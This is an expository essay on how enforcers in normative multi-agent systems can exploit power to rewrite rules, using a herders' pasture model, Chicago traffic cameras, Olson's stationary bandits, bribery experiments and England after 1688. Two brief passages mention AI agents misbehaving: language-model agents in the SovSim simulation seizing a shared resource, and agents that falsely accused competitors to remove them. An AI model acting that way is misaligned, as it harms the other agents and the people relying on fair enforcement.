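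Reassigning a duty is a larger power than changing a fine. In another example from *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, two cars meet at opposite ends of a narrow road. The norm lets the first car go and makes the second wait or pay a €10,000 fine. One possible alteration makes the first car wait instead and pay the same fine if it moves, so a driver can now be fined for doing what the norm used to allow. Dell'Anna and his co-authors warn that the effects of alterations are hard to predict, and a designer can't list every possible alteration in advance, as they can with fines.

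The digital signature falls between the two. Deciding that it counts as a signature changes what people can do, but it needn't take away anything they were already entitled to. A designer could let enforcers settle new cases like this one but bar them from reversing how the norm applies to cases it already covers.

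## What an enforcer gains by rewriting the rules

An enforcer that can make lawful behaviour a violation can use the existing systems of detection and punishment against agents who were doing nothing wrong. Grossi and colleagues show that a small change to the rules is enough to do this.

### Moving the violation label

In the blocks example from Grossi and his co-authors, the enforcer gets 1 for punishing an arm that moved two blocks and 1 for rewarding an arm that moved only one. Suppose the designer wants the enforcer to punish the arm whatever it does. The designer could go back to the game without an enforcer, replace the two enforcement norms with a single norm that forbids every reward, and set up new payoffs so that the enforcer follows it. It is quicker to add one constitutive norm, under which moving block B onto block C also leads to a violation. The enforcement norms can stay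 the same because they cover violations without listing which moves are violations, so the enforcer now gets 1 for punishing the formerly legal move and 0 for rewarding it. Grossi and his co-authors describe the new system as getting the old enforcement mechanism "for free".

The quick way works because "violation" is an intermediate concept, meaning that some norms determine when it applies and others attach consequences to it. "Adult" is another such concept in many legal systems. A parliament that lowers the age of adulthood changes who can sign a contract or make a will, without amending the law on contracts or wills.

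After the change, the arm gets 0 for either move, so it no longer has a reason to prefer the one the designer originally wanted.

The enforcer in this example would have no motive to make such a change itself, since it gets 1 for following its norms under either definition. It would have a motive if punishing brought it something that rewarding didn't, such as a share of the fine.

### Changing a rule without amending it

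If the authority lets an enforcer decide which acts count as violations, as in Boella and van der Torre's model, the enforcer can change a rule in practice by changing which acts it counts. It may not need the power to add a constitutive norm.

Chicago's speed cameras show how much can depend on such a decision. The city runs the cameras, decides how far over the limit drivers must be to get a ticket, and collects the fines. Until March 2021, the threshold was 11 miles per hour over the limit. The city then lowered it to 6 without changing the posted limits. According to WBEZ's *Would lowering the citywide speed limit actually slow down Chicago drivers?* (2024), the cameras recorded just over 27,000 violations in February 2021 and more than 326,000 in March, while the number of cameras rose only from about 125 to 138. Traffic was probably light that February because of the pandemic, so the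 new threshold may not explain the whole increase. But in the year to February 2024, the cameras recorded about three times as many violations as in the last year under the old threshold, although the city had also added cameras by then.

The city made that change openly. The City Council approved it as part of the 2021 budget, according to ProPublica's *Chicago’s Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*. Mayor Lori Lightfoot defended it as a safety measure after a rise in traffic deaths, but many observers called it a money grab.

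A change to the red-light cameras was much harder to see. Illinois expects a yellow light to last three seconds but allows tickets when it falls slightly short, because small fluctuations in the electrical current can shorten it. For years the city ticketed drivers only if the yellow had lasted the full 3.0 seconds. In 2014, it told a new contractor to accept 2.9. Neither the lights nor the law had changed, but the new standard produced 77,000 more tickets, worth $7.7 million, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib’s Red Light Cam Spin* (2014). ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says* notes that the city had not announced the change. Hearing officers, who work independently of the transport department, began to see the tickets and threw some out. The city went back to 3.0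 seconds that September.

Even a detector's settings can have this effect. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Red Light Camera Program Management* (2014) describes an intersection where the speed that triggered the camera dropped from 15 miles per hour to as little as 5 for about seven weeks in 2011. Drivers there received 1,618 extra citations as a result. At another intersection, a broken detector may have missed as many as 45,444 violations over four and a half years.

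None of this proves that the city was motivated by money. The inspector general's office found no evidence that the city or its contractor had manipulated the cameras to raise the number of violations, though it couldn't rule this out because maintenance records were missing. The inspector general, Joe Ferguson, also pointed out that the drivers ticketed under the 2.9-second standard had still run a red light. That makes reinterpretation hard to control, because an enforcer that has been lenient can usually defend a stricter reading by pointing to the text of the norm, and no one can tell its motive from the tickets.

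### Choosing obligations to suit oneself

An enforcer with full power to change the rules isn't limited to their existing wording. In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos ask which new obligations an agent with this power should create to achieve its own goals.

In this model, an obligation has a target, the agent that must do something, and a creditor, the agent that wants it done. The target may not care about the obligation. It complies only to avoid what would happen if it didn't. Each agent ranks possible courses of events by how often it achieves its goals and how often other agents violate obligations owed to it.

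To decide whether a new obligation is worth creating, its creator compares the system's equilibria with and without the obligation. Every new equilibrium must be at least as good for the creator as every old one. If the creator is indifferent between them, the new system must have at least one equilibrium but fewer than the old system, so that the agents can more easily settle on the same outcome.

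Oren and his co-authors apply this to a library. A student wants to keep a book for two weeks, but the library wants it back after one. The student would rather return the book early than pay a fine, but the library has no power to fine anyone. The system therefore has two equilibria, one where the student returns the book on time and one where they don't. The library can oblige a finance agent to fine the student if the book is late, without imposing another duty on the student. That leaves only one equilibrium, where the student returns the book on time and pays nothing.

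The library's new obligation passes the test because it benefits the library, and the student's preferences matter only for predicting what the student will do. The result is reasonable enough here, but if the library wanted fines more than books, the same test could favour a one-hour loan period, provided that some students would still borrow. The method finds the rules that best serve whichever agent has the power to change them.

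### Two herders and an enforcer that keeps the fines

In a small example, two herders share a pasture under an enforcer that wants revenue. Each herder earns 10 from moderate use or 14 from overuse, but overuse reduces the other's earnings by 5. Either herder can leave and earn 3 elsewhere, but stays if leaving would be no better. The enforcer sees everything, knows all these payoffs and keeps all the fines. Nobody can vote down its rule changes.

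The table shows four sets of charges and what follows from each.

| Case | Charge for moderate use | Charge for overuse | What both herders do | Each herder gets | Enforcer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No rule | 0 | 0 | Overuse | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| (b) Fine for overuse | 0 | 6 | Moderate use | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| (c) Fine for any use | 6 | 6 | Overuse | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| (d) Two charges | 7 | 12 | Moderate use | 3 | 14 | 20 |

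In case (a), a herder gains 4 by overusing, whatever the other does. The herder gets 14 instead of 10 if the other is moderate, and 9 instead of 5 if the other overuses. Both therefore overuse and get 14 − 5 = 9 each, although they would have had 10 each if both had been moderate.

In case (b), the designer sets a fine of 6 for overuse. If the other herder chooses moderate use, overuse now yields 14 − 6 = 8, compared with 10 for moderate use. If the other herder overuses, the payoffs are 3 and 5. Both herders therefore choose moderate use and get 10. The enforcer has done its job but earns nothing, because nobody breaks the rule.

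Even an enforcer that could change only the amount of this fine would have a reason to set it too low to stop overuse. Any fine above 4 stops overuse and brings in no money. With a fine of 3, both herders overuse, pay the fine and keep 6 each, and the enforcer collects 6.

Garoupa and Klerman (2002), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with a Rent-Seeking Government*, conclude that a government that mainly wants revenue is laxer about major crimes than one that maximises social welfare. It is also more aggressive about minor ones, such as parking violations, if offenders have enough money to pay.

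In case (c), the enforcer can also change the definition of a violation. It keeps the fine at 6 but applies it to any use of the pasture, as the designer in the blocks example extended the violation label to the legal move. If the other herder is moderate, moderate use yields 4 and overuse yields 8, so overuse is again worth 4 more. Both herders overuse and get 14 − 5 − 6 = 3, which is just enough to keep them there. The enforcer collects 12. No other uniform charge collects more. If the enforcer charges more than 6, at least one herder leaves, and the most it can take from a single remaining herder is 14 − 3 = 11.

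In case (d), the enforcer charges 7 for moderate use and 12 for overuse. If the other herder is moderate, a herder keeps 10 − 7 = 3 from moderate use and 14 − 12 = 2 from overuse. Both herders choose moderate use, and the enforcer collects 14. No set of charges could bring in more, because the pasture yields at most 20 and each herder has to keep 3.

The herders behave the same way in cases (b) and (d), and the total is 20 in both. The only difference is that 14 units have moved from the herders to the enforcer. In case (c), the herders lose the same 14 units, but the enforcer gains only 12 because the herders are damaging each other's grazing again. Rule-changing power first redistributes what the agents produce, and it destroys value only when the new rule no longer deters the harm that the old one prevented.

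The difference between (c) and (d) matters only to the enforcer, because the herders get 3 in either case, a third of what they had with no rule. A designer who judged the system by total output would rate (d) as highly as (b), but one who built it for the herders would consider (d) as bad as (c).

The totals also leave out any cost of a fine beyond what the herder pays. *Law Enforcement with Rent Dissipation* models officials who compete for shares of the fine revenue and waste some of it in the contest. If the enforcer in case (d) were two wardens who spent 4 of the 14 units competing for the rest, the total would be 16, which is lower than the total with no rule.

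Chicago's speed cameras resemble case (d) in that the worse offence still costs more. The city charges $35 for driving 6 to 10 miles per hour over the limit and $100 for anything faster. City officials told ProPublica that average speeds past the cameras had fallen by about 1 mile per hour since the city lowered the threshold, and that fewer drivers were getting the $100 ticket. But nobody had studied the lower threshold's effect on safety in any depth. Tucker's *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact* reports on a university study that found cameras cut fatal and serious crashes by 15%, but the data came from 2015 to 2017, well before the change.

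Another difference is that Chicago's drivers can avoid the fine by slowing down, whereas a herder in case (d) pays 7 even when behaving as well as possible. As a rough check on a proposed rule, a designer can ask whether an agent can avoid the sanction without leaving, because if it can't, the "fine" is a charge for taking part.

### What the enforcer needs to know

Case (d) depends on perfect monitoring. Before charges, overuse is worth 4 more to a herder than moderate use, and the two charges differ by only 5. Suppose the enforcer mistakes overuse for moderate use a quarter of the time. The average charge for overuse is then 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 7 = 10.75. If the other herder is moderate, a herder now earns 3.25 from overuse and 3 from moderate use, so overuse is worthwhile again. The enforcer could fix this by raising the higher charge to 13, if the herders can pay it.

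Mistakes in the other direction are harder to fix. If the enforcer mistakes one moderate herder in ten for an overuser, moderate use costs an average of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 12 = 7.5. A moderate herder then keeps 2.5, so it does better to leave. Raising the charge for overuse would make this worse.

An enforcer that can't tell the two kinds of use apart has to charge the same for both, and the most it can then collect is 12, as in case (c). Case (c) may therefore be the best that a self-interested enforcer with poor information can do, rather than a result of carelessness. Better monitoring would make that enforcer less destructive without making it less self-interested.

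The enforcer also has to know the payoffs. A charge of 7 leaves the herders no margin, so if leaving actually pays 4, both leave and the enforcer gets nothing. Charges of 6 and 11 would keep them in either case and bring in 12. The higher charges bring in 14 if the herders stay, so they are worth the risk only if the chance of being wrong is below one in seven (14 × 6/7 = 12). An enforcer in the pasture could use estimates like those Dell'Anna and colleagues gave their traffic software to find the highest charge each herder would accept.

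### Roving and stationary bandits

How long the enforcer expects to stay matters too. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government around this in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which asks why people would prefer a ruler who robs them continuously to bandits who rob them and move on. He took the puzzle from the history of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the forces of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Warlords like Feng taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

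A roving bandit has little reason to leave anything behind, because he won't be there to benefit from it. People who expect such raids produce little. A stationary bandit monopolises theft in his territory and collects it as a regular tax. He takes only part of what people produce so that they keep producing, and he protects them from other thieves. Olson calls the stationary bandit's stake in the territory's output an "encompassing interest".

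The size of that stake determines how much harm a ruler will tolerate. A ruler who takes a third of all income gets a third of any increase, so he will pay for roads or policing until the last dollar spent adds three dollars to the country's income. If a third is also the rate that brings in the most tax, collecting the last dollar of tax lowers the country's income by three dollars, of which he loses one. A ruling majority that also earned a third of the country's income in the market would lose two of those three dollars, so it would choose a lower tax. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority that earns market income always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that one that earns a large enough share redistributes nothing.

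If a designer gave the enforcer its own animals on the pasture, the enforcer would have a reason to prevent overuse, but it could still take the 14 units in case (d). Olson's majority holds back because taxes discourage people from producing. The charges in case (d) don't reduce output, so an enforcer with its own animals would lose nothing by imposing them. In this respect, the enforcer can take more than Olson's stationary bandit, who taxes income and has to stop when people start to work less. The enforcer sets a separate charge for each action and takes everything above what the herders could get elsewhere.

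Both depend on the enforcer expecting to stay in power for a long time. According to Olson, a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more now than the tax it will yield during his remaining time in power. Suppose each herder's animals would sell for 30. At 7 a season, the enforcer in case (d) would collect 28 from each herder over four seasons and 35 over five. If it expects to stay for only four, it gains more by declaring that keeping animals is a violation and seizing them at once. Olson's stationary bandit likewise becomes a roving one when he stops caring about the future. However, herders who foresaw the seizure would have brought fewer animals.

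This creates a problem for designers who rely on enforcers to control one another. Rotating two wardens frequently would make it harder for them to keep a pact of silence, but a warden who will soon move on has less reason to preserve what the ordinary agents produce. Olson thinks similar reasoning helps explain why people once favoured hereditary monarchy. A king who expects his son to succeed him has a reason to care about the country after his death, even if the son is unlikely to be the best person for the job.

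*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces SovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents draw on a shared resource and one of them has the formal right to take everything that remains. That agent can act like a roving bandit even though it stays in the group. In the earlier simulations that the paper reviews, agents either all had the same choices or faced sanctions imposed from outside.

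Olson also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that this treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. The objection also applies to software. A designer may know that an enforcer keeps the fines without knowing what else it would gain from a rule. Ye and Steinhardt's false accusers, for instance, gained by removing competitors, not by collecting fines. If an enforcer valued an empty pasture at more than 14, it would set charges that no herder could afford, however many seasons it expected to stay.

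## How ordinary agents respond, and why an enforcer may limit itself

In case (d) of the pasture example, the enforcer leaves each herder exactly what it could earn elsewhere. This assumes that a herder either grazes and pays or walks away. Agents who dislike a new rule can usually do more than comply or leave. They can also break the rule, bribe the enforcer to overlook the breach, put less into the system beforehand, or resist together. Some of these responses reduce the enforcer's earnings so much that it would earn more with less power.

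### Complying with a changed rule

Whether an agent complies depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, turn this into a test for any proposed set of norms. They describe a system by its possible states and the moves between them, and treat a normative system as a list of forbidden moves. Each agent ranks its goals and judges a system by the highest-ranked goal that the system guarantees. The agents then play a game in which each chooses whether to comply with the norms. An agent's payoff is its improvement over having no norms.

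In their example, two agents want a resource that only one of them can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or pass it on. The norm forbids keeping it, so the resource should go back and forth.

| | Second complies | Second ignores the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **First complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First ignores the norm** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are better off if everyone complies than if there is no norm, a property Ågotnes and colleagues call individual rationality. But compliance is an equilibrium only if no agent gains by being the only one to ignore the norm, and here either agent can get 3 instead of 2 by doing so.

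Case (d) in the pasture does the opposite. The agents in the original model face no sanctions, but the same two conditions apply once the payoffs include the enforcer's charges. Compliance is an equilibrium, but each herder gets 3 instead of the 9 it got with no rule. So a designer who sees every agent obeying a changed rule can't conclude that the change helped the agents.

In case (c), where any use of the pasture is a violation, compliance isn't an equilibrium. If both herders obeyed by leaving, each would earn 3, but one that stayed and overused the pasture would earn 14 − 6 = 8. This incentive to break the rule benefits an enforcer that gets its income from fines.

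Checking whether compliance with a given set of norms is an equilibrium takes a manageable amount of computation. Determining whether any set of norms meets this condition is NP-complete, even with two agents. A designer can therefore check an enforcer's proposals one at a time much more easily than it can search for the best rule.

Ågotnes and colleagues also work out which agents could be harmed by a new prohibition. If a resident's goal is that no lorry ever uses her street, a prohibition that everyone obeys can't spoil that goal, because it only removes possible futures. A haulier whose goal is that some route stays open may lose from a new prohibition, but never from a repeal.

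### Breaking the rule

An agent may break a norm because the sanction is less of a burden than obeying. Boella and van der Torre's *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems* adds several other reasons, including conflicting obligations and inability to comply. For example, a member of a file-sharing community may be required to offer disk space but have already used up its quota. Raising the fine would not enable that member to comply, so an enforcer that keeps adding obligations may end up punishing agents that cannot obey.

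The agent may also expect to escape punishment, and it can act to make that more likely. In Boella and van der Torre's violation game, it can change the situation so that the normative system's other goals take priority, for example by attacking the system's servers. If the system can't both stop the attack and apply the sanction, and stopping the attack has higher priority, it will drop the sanction. An agent can even gain from committing a second offence if the system has to punish that offence first and the sanction for it is lighter.

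Disobedience can also give the institution useful information. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of deliberate violation and proposes a different response to each.

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction it and review the monitoring |
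| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Waive the sanction and keep the norm |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks, and accept a ban | Sanction them and record the protest for a review of the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that they can afford the fines | Sanction it and exclude it from the reform process |

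An institution would learn more from this than from a count of violations. The design exists only on paper, however, and Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes an infallible institution. A self-interested enforcer could easily abuse it, because a violation counts as civil disobedience only if the institution accepts the agent's explanation. Otherwise it usually falls into the default category, direct disobedience. The enforcer may even profit from the protest, since in case (d) a herder who openly overuses the pasture pays 12 instead of 7. If violations are to inform rule changes, someone other than the enforcer should read the explanations.

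### Bribing the enforcer

A bribe can have the same effect as a rule change. Suppose the enforcer in case (b) agrees to ignore overuse in return for a bribe of 3 from each herder, which is half the fine. Both herders then overuse and keep 6 each instead of 10, and the enforcer collects 6 instead of nothing, just as if it had openly cut the fine to 3.

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna and three colleagues published in 2017 to see how people behave in such a position. In Canada, 274 participants played in groups of four to seven. Each player divided some money between themselves and a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool and shared it equally, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did best by letting the others pay. In each round, one randomly chosen player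 became the leader and could use tax money to punish others.

In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader money. For each player, the leader chose whether to take the offer, punish the player or do nothing. Bribes were tempting because the leader kept all of the money. For example, if six people share a pool that doubles, the leader gets 33 cents from a dollar put in the pool but the whole dollar from a bribe.

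Average contributions to the pool fell by 25% when bribery was possible. The researchers also varied how hard leaders could punish, and the odds that a leader took a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones. In the ordinary game, stronger leaders are supposed to produce more cooperation, because players have more to fear from contributing nothing.

The researchers then tried some remedies. Under partial transparency, the players saw how much the leader had contributed to the pool. Under full transparency, they also saw every bribe and what the leader did about it. The results depended on the leader's strength and on how much the pool multiplied contributions:

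- When leaders were strong and the multiplier was low, full transparency brought contributions almost back to where they were without bribery. Partial transparency made no difference.
- When the multiplier was high, both kinds helped, full transparency more than partial, but contributions stayed below the level without bribery.
- When leaders were weak and the multiplier was low, full transparency had no effect, and partial transparency reduced contributions further.

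Muthukrishna and his colleagues attribute the last result to what the players learned. Most leaders contributed little, so publishing their contributions taught the other players that this was normal, and a weak leader couldn't punish them enough to change their minds. Forcing leaders to put all their own money into the pool may also have backfired in this setting, though the researchers warn that this treatment is harder to interpret.

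The experiment tests discretion in enforcement, not power over the rules. A leader could decide whom to punish but couldn't raise the tax or redefine what players owed. The leader also changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation, which removed one possible restraint on leaders. This made them closer to Olson's roving bandits than to officials who expect to keep their posts.

Evolutionary models, in which strategies spread when they do well, also cover corrupt punishment but not rule change, and their results are more mixed. Earlier work, including a 2011 model by Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán, found that punishers who cheat without being punished can still keep everyone else cooperating. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) shows that this arrangement breaks down if cooperators make small payments to punishers. Honest punishers then take over,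 even if they remain more powerful than everyone else, and the society ends up better off. Such payments give an enforcer a stake in good behaviour, which the enforcer in case (b) lacks.

Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2014), in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, studied a central authority that some agents can bribe. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary, bribing a powerful authority can completely destroy cooperation, and a weaker authority works better because it lets agents punish one another. In the Canadian experiment only the leader could punish, which may be why weak leaders helped so little. A designer who weakens an enforcer to make it less worth bribing has to leave ordinary agents some way to deal with violators themselves.

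### Leaving or investing less

The herders' outside option limits what the enforcer can charge, but it protects them less if they have to invest before they know the rule. Suppose each herder must spend 4 on fencing before it can graze, and the enforcer sets the charges afterwards. The herder can't get the 4 back by then, so the enforcer can ignore it and still charge 7 for moderate use and 12 for overuse. A herder that anticipates this expects 10 − 7 − 4 = −1, compared with 3 for staying away. A herder that came alone would do no better, because the enforcer would take 11 of its 14. So no herder comes, and the enforcer earns 0.

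Promising a low charge won't help if the enforcer can break the promise once the fences are up. Suppose instead that something outside its control fixes the charges at 3 for moderate use and 8 for overuse. If one herder is moderate, the other gets 7 from moderate use and 6 from overuse. After paying for the fence, each herder has 3, which is just enough to make it willing to take part. The enforcer earns 6.

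| | Each herder, after fencing | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer free to set charges, herders enter | −1 | 14 |
| Enforcer free to set charges, herders stay away | 3 | 0 |
| Charges fixed at 3 and 8, herders enter | 3 | 6 |

The enforcer would prefer the outcome in the first row, but herders who can foresee it will never let it happen, so the enforcer is choosing between 0 without a limit and 6 with one. In economics, a credible commitment is a promise that the promiser will have no chance or no reason to break. Here the enforcer receives the whole gain from making one, so it would ask for the limit itself.

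The limit has to be complete, though. If it caps the charge for moderate use at 3 but lets the enforcer set the charge for overuse, the enforcer would cut that charge to 6. Both herders would then overuse the pasture and keep 3 each before the cost of the fence, and the enforcer would collect 12. If both charges were fixed but the enforcer could declare that all grazing counts as overuse, one herder would leave, the other would stay and pay 8, and the enforcer would be 2 better off. Herders who expected either change would stay away, so a cap on one charge may attract nobody.

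Reputation can sometimes replace a binding limit. Suppose the herders need new fences every season and would never return after a broken promise. An enforcer that keeps its word earns 6 a season, and one that breaks it earns 14 once. If the chance of another season is always q, keeping the promise is worth 6/(1 − q) on average, which is at least 14 when q is at least 4/7. An enforcer with a higher q than that will keep its promise even though nobody can enforce it, but will break it if a threat to its position lowers q below 4/7.

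### England after 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this reasoning to explain a change in English public finance. They argue that the same rule has different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it. People invest less when they expect the ruler to alter their rights for his own benefit. Reputation was a poor safeguard in early modern Europe because rulers were often at war, and a king who might lose his throne cared little about whether he could borrow the next year.

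The early Stuart kings borrowed mostly by force. In 1617, James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8% on its own authority, and it didn't repay the lenders until 1628.

After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament also earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694, the government's lenders formed the Bank of England, which handled government loans. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments too, and the government would have found it hard to use the rest of the loan.

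Lenders responded by lending the government far more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to around 40%. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% at the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. Like the enforcer in the pasture, the Crown gained from the limits on its power, since William could now afford a major war against France.

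Later historians have challenged almost every part of this account. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, find that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run. Cox describes other critics who argue that the important changes were more technical than political and had built up slowly since the Civil War.

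Pincus and Robinson agree in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* (2011) that the 1688 revolution mattered for the economy, but deny that it did so by solving a commitment problem. They argue that power shifted from the king's private advisers to party ministries, and that the Whigs who dominated those ministries had a programme to modernise the economy.

North and Weingast's own figures show that interest rates fell slowly. The government paid 6.3% on a loan in 1697, 8% in 1698 and 6.25% in 1707. The jump in lending is better evidence for their argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of commitment, because Parliament also voted much more tax revenue. Lenders may have trusted the government more, or just seen that it could now afford to pay.

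This doesn't change the arithmetic in the pasture example, where the herders know that the limit will hold, but real lenders had to find out whether a limit would hold. A designer who caps an enforcer's charges therefore shouldn't expect agents to invest right away as much as they would after seeing the cap survive a crisis.

### Resisting together

If no outside body can hold the enforcer to a limit, the ordinary agents may have to do it. Suppose the herders have built their fences on the promise of a charge of 3, and the enforcer raises it to 7. The enforcer can force one herder to pay, but not both at once. Refusing costs a herder 1. If both refuse, the charge goes back to 3 and each keeps 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. A herder who refuses alone has to pay 7 anyway. The table leaves out the cost of the fences, which is the same in every case.

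| | Second refuses | Second pays |
|---|---|---|
| **First refuses** | 6, 6 | 2, 3 |
| **First pays** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

There are two equilibria, one in which both herders refuse to pay and one in which both pay. Each herder prefers to refuse if it expects the other to refuse, and to pay otherwise. An enforcer that expects both to refuse has no reason to raise the charge, so the limit holds without anyone having to resist.

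Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. He argues that limits on officials last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them. He adds that citizens' differences make it hard for them to solve the problem unaided.

An enforcer can create such differences deliberately. Suppose it charges the first herder 7 and the second only 1. The second keeps 9, more than the 6 it would have after a successful joint refusal, so it pays the charge. The first can't win by refusing alone. The enforcer collects 8, compared with 6 under the promised charge of 3 each, and has overcharged only one herder.

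James II tried something similar. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many boroughs that shut out its Whig opponents. Those boroughs returned 104 members of Parliament, only one of whom was a Whig. According to North and Weingast, the Crown would have faced few checks if this had succeeded. But James then turned on his own supporters, much as if the enforcer in the pasture had raised the second herder's charge as well, and they joined the opposition and helped to remove him.

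The settlement that followed, like the Declaration of Rights soon afterwards, set out the conduct that would justify removing a monarch, so people would know when to act together next time. The fates of Charles I and James II made the threat believable. A designer can do something similar for software agents by publishing the cap and every agent's charges, so that each herder can see when its neighbour is overcharged. If all charges had to be equal, herders could also see that favouring one of them was a breach, although the favoured herder would still have little reason to object until it feared being next.

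Publishing who refuses and who pays is riskier. If most agents have been giving in, seeing the record could lead the rest to give in too, much as news of the leaders' low contributions influenced participants in the Canadian experiment.

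## Who can block a change, and what blocking costs

Herders who resist together can reverse a bad rule, but only after the enforcer has imposed it, and only if each expects the other to refuse. A designer can instead give someone the power to block a change before it takes effect. This power lets its holder narrow the set of rules that could replace the status quo, but not choose a new one.

### A veto and a vote in the pasture

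Suppose the status quo is case (b), where the fine for overuse is 6, each herder gets 10 and the enforcer gets nothing. If either herder can block any change, a new rule can pass only if it leaves each of them with at least 10. The pasture yields at most 20, so no rule that passes can give the enforcer anything.

Now suppose the enforcer and the two herders vote, and two votes pass a change. The enforcer proposes to charge the second herder 7, give 2 of that to the first and keep the rest. It sets the charges for overuse high enough that both herders still choose moderate use.

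| | First herder | Second herder | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Proposal | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Vote | For | Against | For |

The proposal passes by two votes to one. The second herder gets 3, the same as in case (d), where the enforcer needed nobody's agreement. A vote therefore protects whoever ends up in the minority much less than a veto does. The enforcer also gets less than the 14 it collected in case (d). It has to leave the first herder with more than 10, so the most it can keep is just under 7.

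With only two herders, taking away the enforcer's vote would solve the problem, because both herders would have to agree to any change. But with three herders who get 10 each, the enforcer could propose to take 7 from one, give 1 to each of the others and keep 5. The two who gain are a majority, so the change would pass without the enforcer's vote.

The result is also unstable. The second herder could respond by proposing 3 for the first herder, 9 for itself and 8 for the enforcer, and the enforcer would support it. Both herders would then do better by returning to the status quo, after which the enforcer could start again. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, notes that theorists have known since Condorcet that majority voting can cycle through the same options. When it does, the outcome depends heavily on who decides what the agents vote on and when they stop.

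### A veto after a drought

Suppose a drought cuts each herder's payoff under the old rule to 6. A new rule, which closes the driest corner of the pasture, would give the first herder 9 and the second 5. The total would rise from 12 to 14, but the second herder blocks the change because it would lose 1.

If the first herder pays the second 2, each gets 7 and both are better off than under the old rule. Any payment between 1 and 3 would leave neither of them worse off. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock relied on such payments in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "The Rule of Unanimity", they consider a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. If the smoke does more damage than it would cost to remove, the residents can pay for the equipment to remove it and still be better off, so everyone could agree to tax the residents and compensate the factory's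 owners.

Buchanan and Tullock set aside the cost of reaching agreement in that example. In the pasture, the second herder knows it will lose 1, but it may say it will lose 2.5 and ask for 3. The first herder can't check this, and may greatly understate its own gain in reply. The drought continues while they argue. The new rule also has to include the payment, because if the first herder had only promised to pay, it would have no reason to do so once the corner was closed.

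Majority voting would make the new rule easier to pass. The enforcer would have the deciding vote but no stake in the result, because it earns nothing under either rule. If it sells that vote, the first herder can pay up to 3 for it and the second only up to 1. The better rule passes, but the payment goes to the enforcer instead of the herder who loses.

### How many agents should have to agree

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock treat the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between the harm an agent expects from decisions others make against its wishes and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The best rule minimizes the total of the two. The expected harm falls as more agents must agree to a change, and reaches zero when all must agree. The time and effort rise steeply as the requirement approaches unanimity.

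Here is an illustration with made-up costs for a group of five herders.

| Herders who must agree | Expected cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Any 2 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Any 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Any 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All 5 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Requiring four out of five gives the lowest total. If the rules could do only half as much harm, the numbers in the second column would halve, and requiring three out of five would give the lowest total, 7.

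Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should require more agreement for some decisions than for others, and close to unanimity for those that could take away people's property or rights. They give the example of towns where a landowner needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours to get an exception to the zoning rules. By the same reasoning, a designer could let a small change to a fine pass with few votes but require nearly everyone's agreement to redefine a violation, because a new definition can harm the herders far more.

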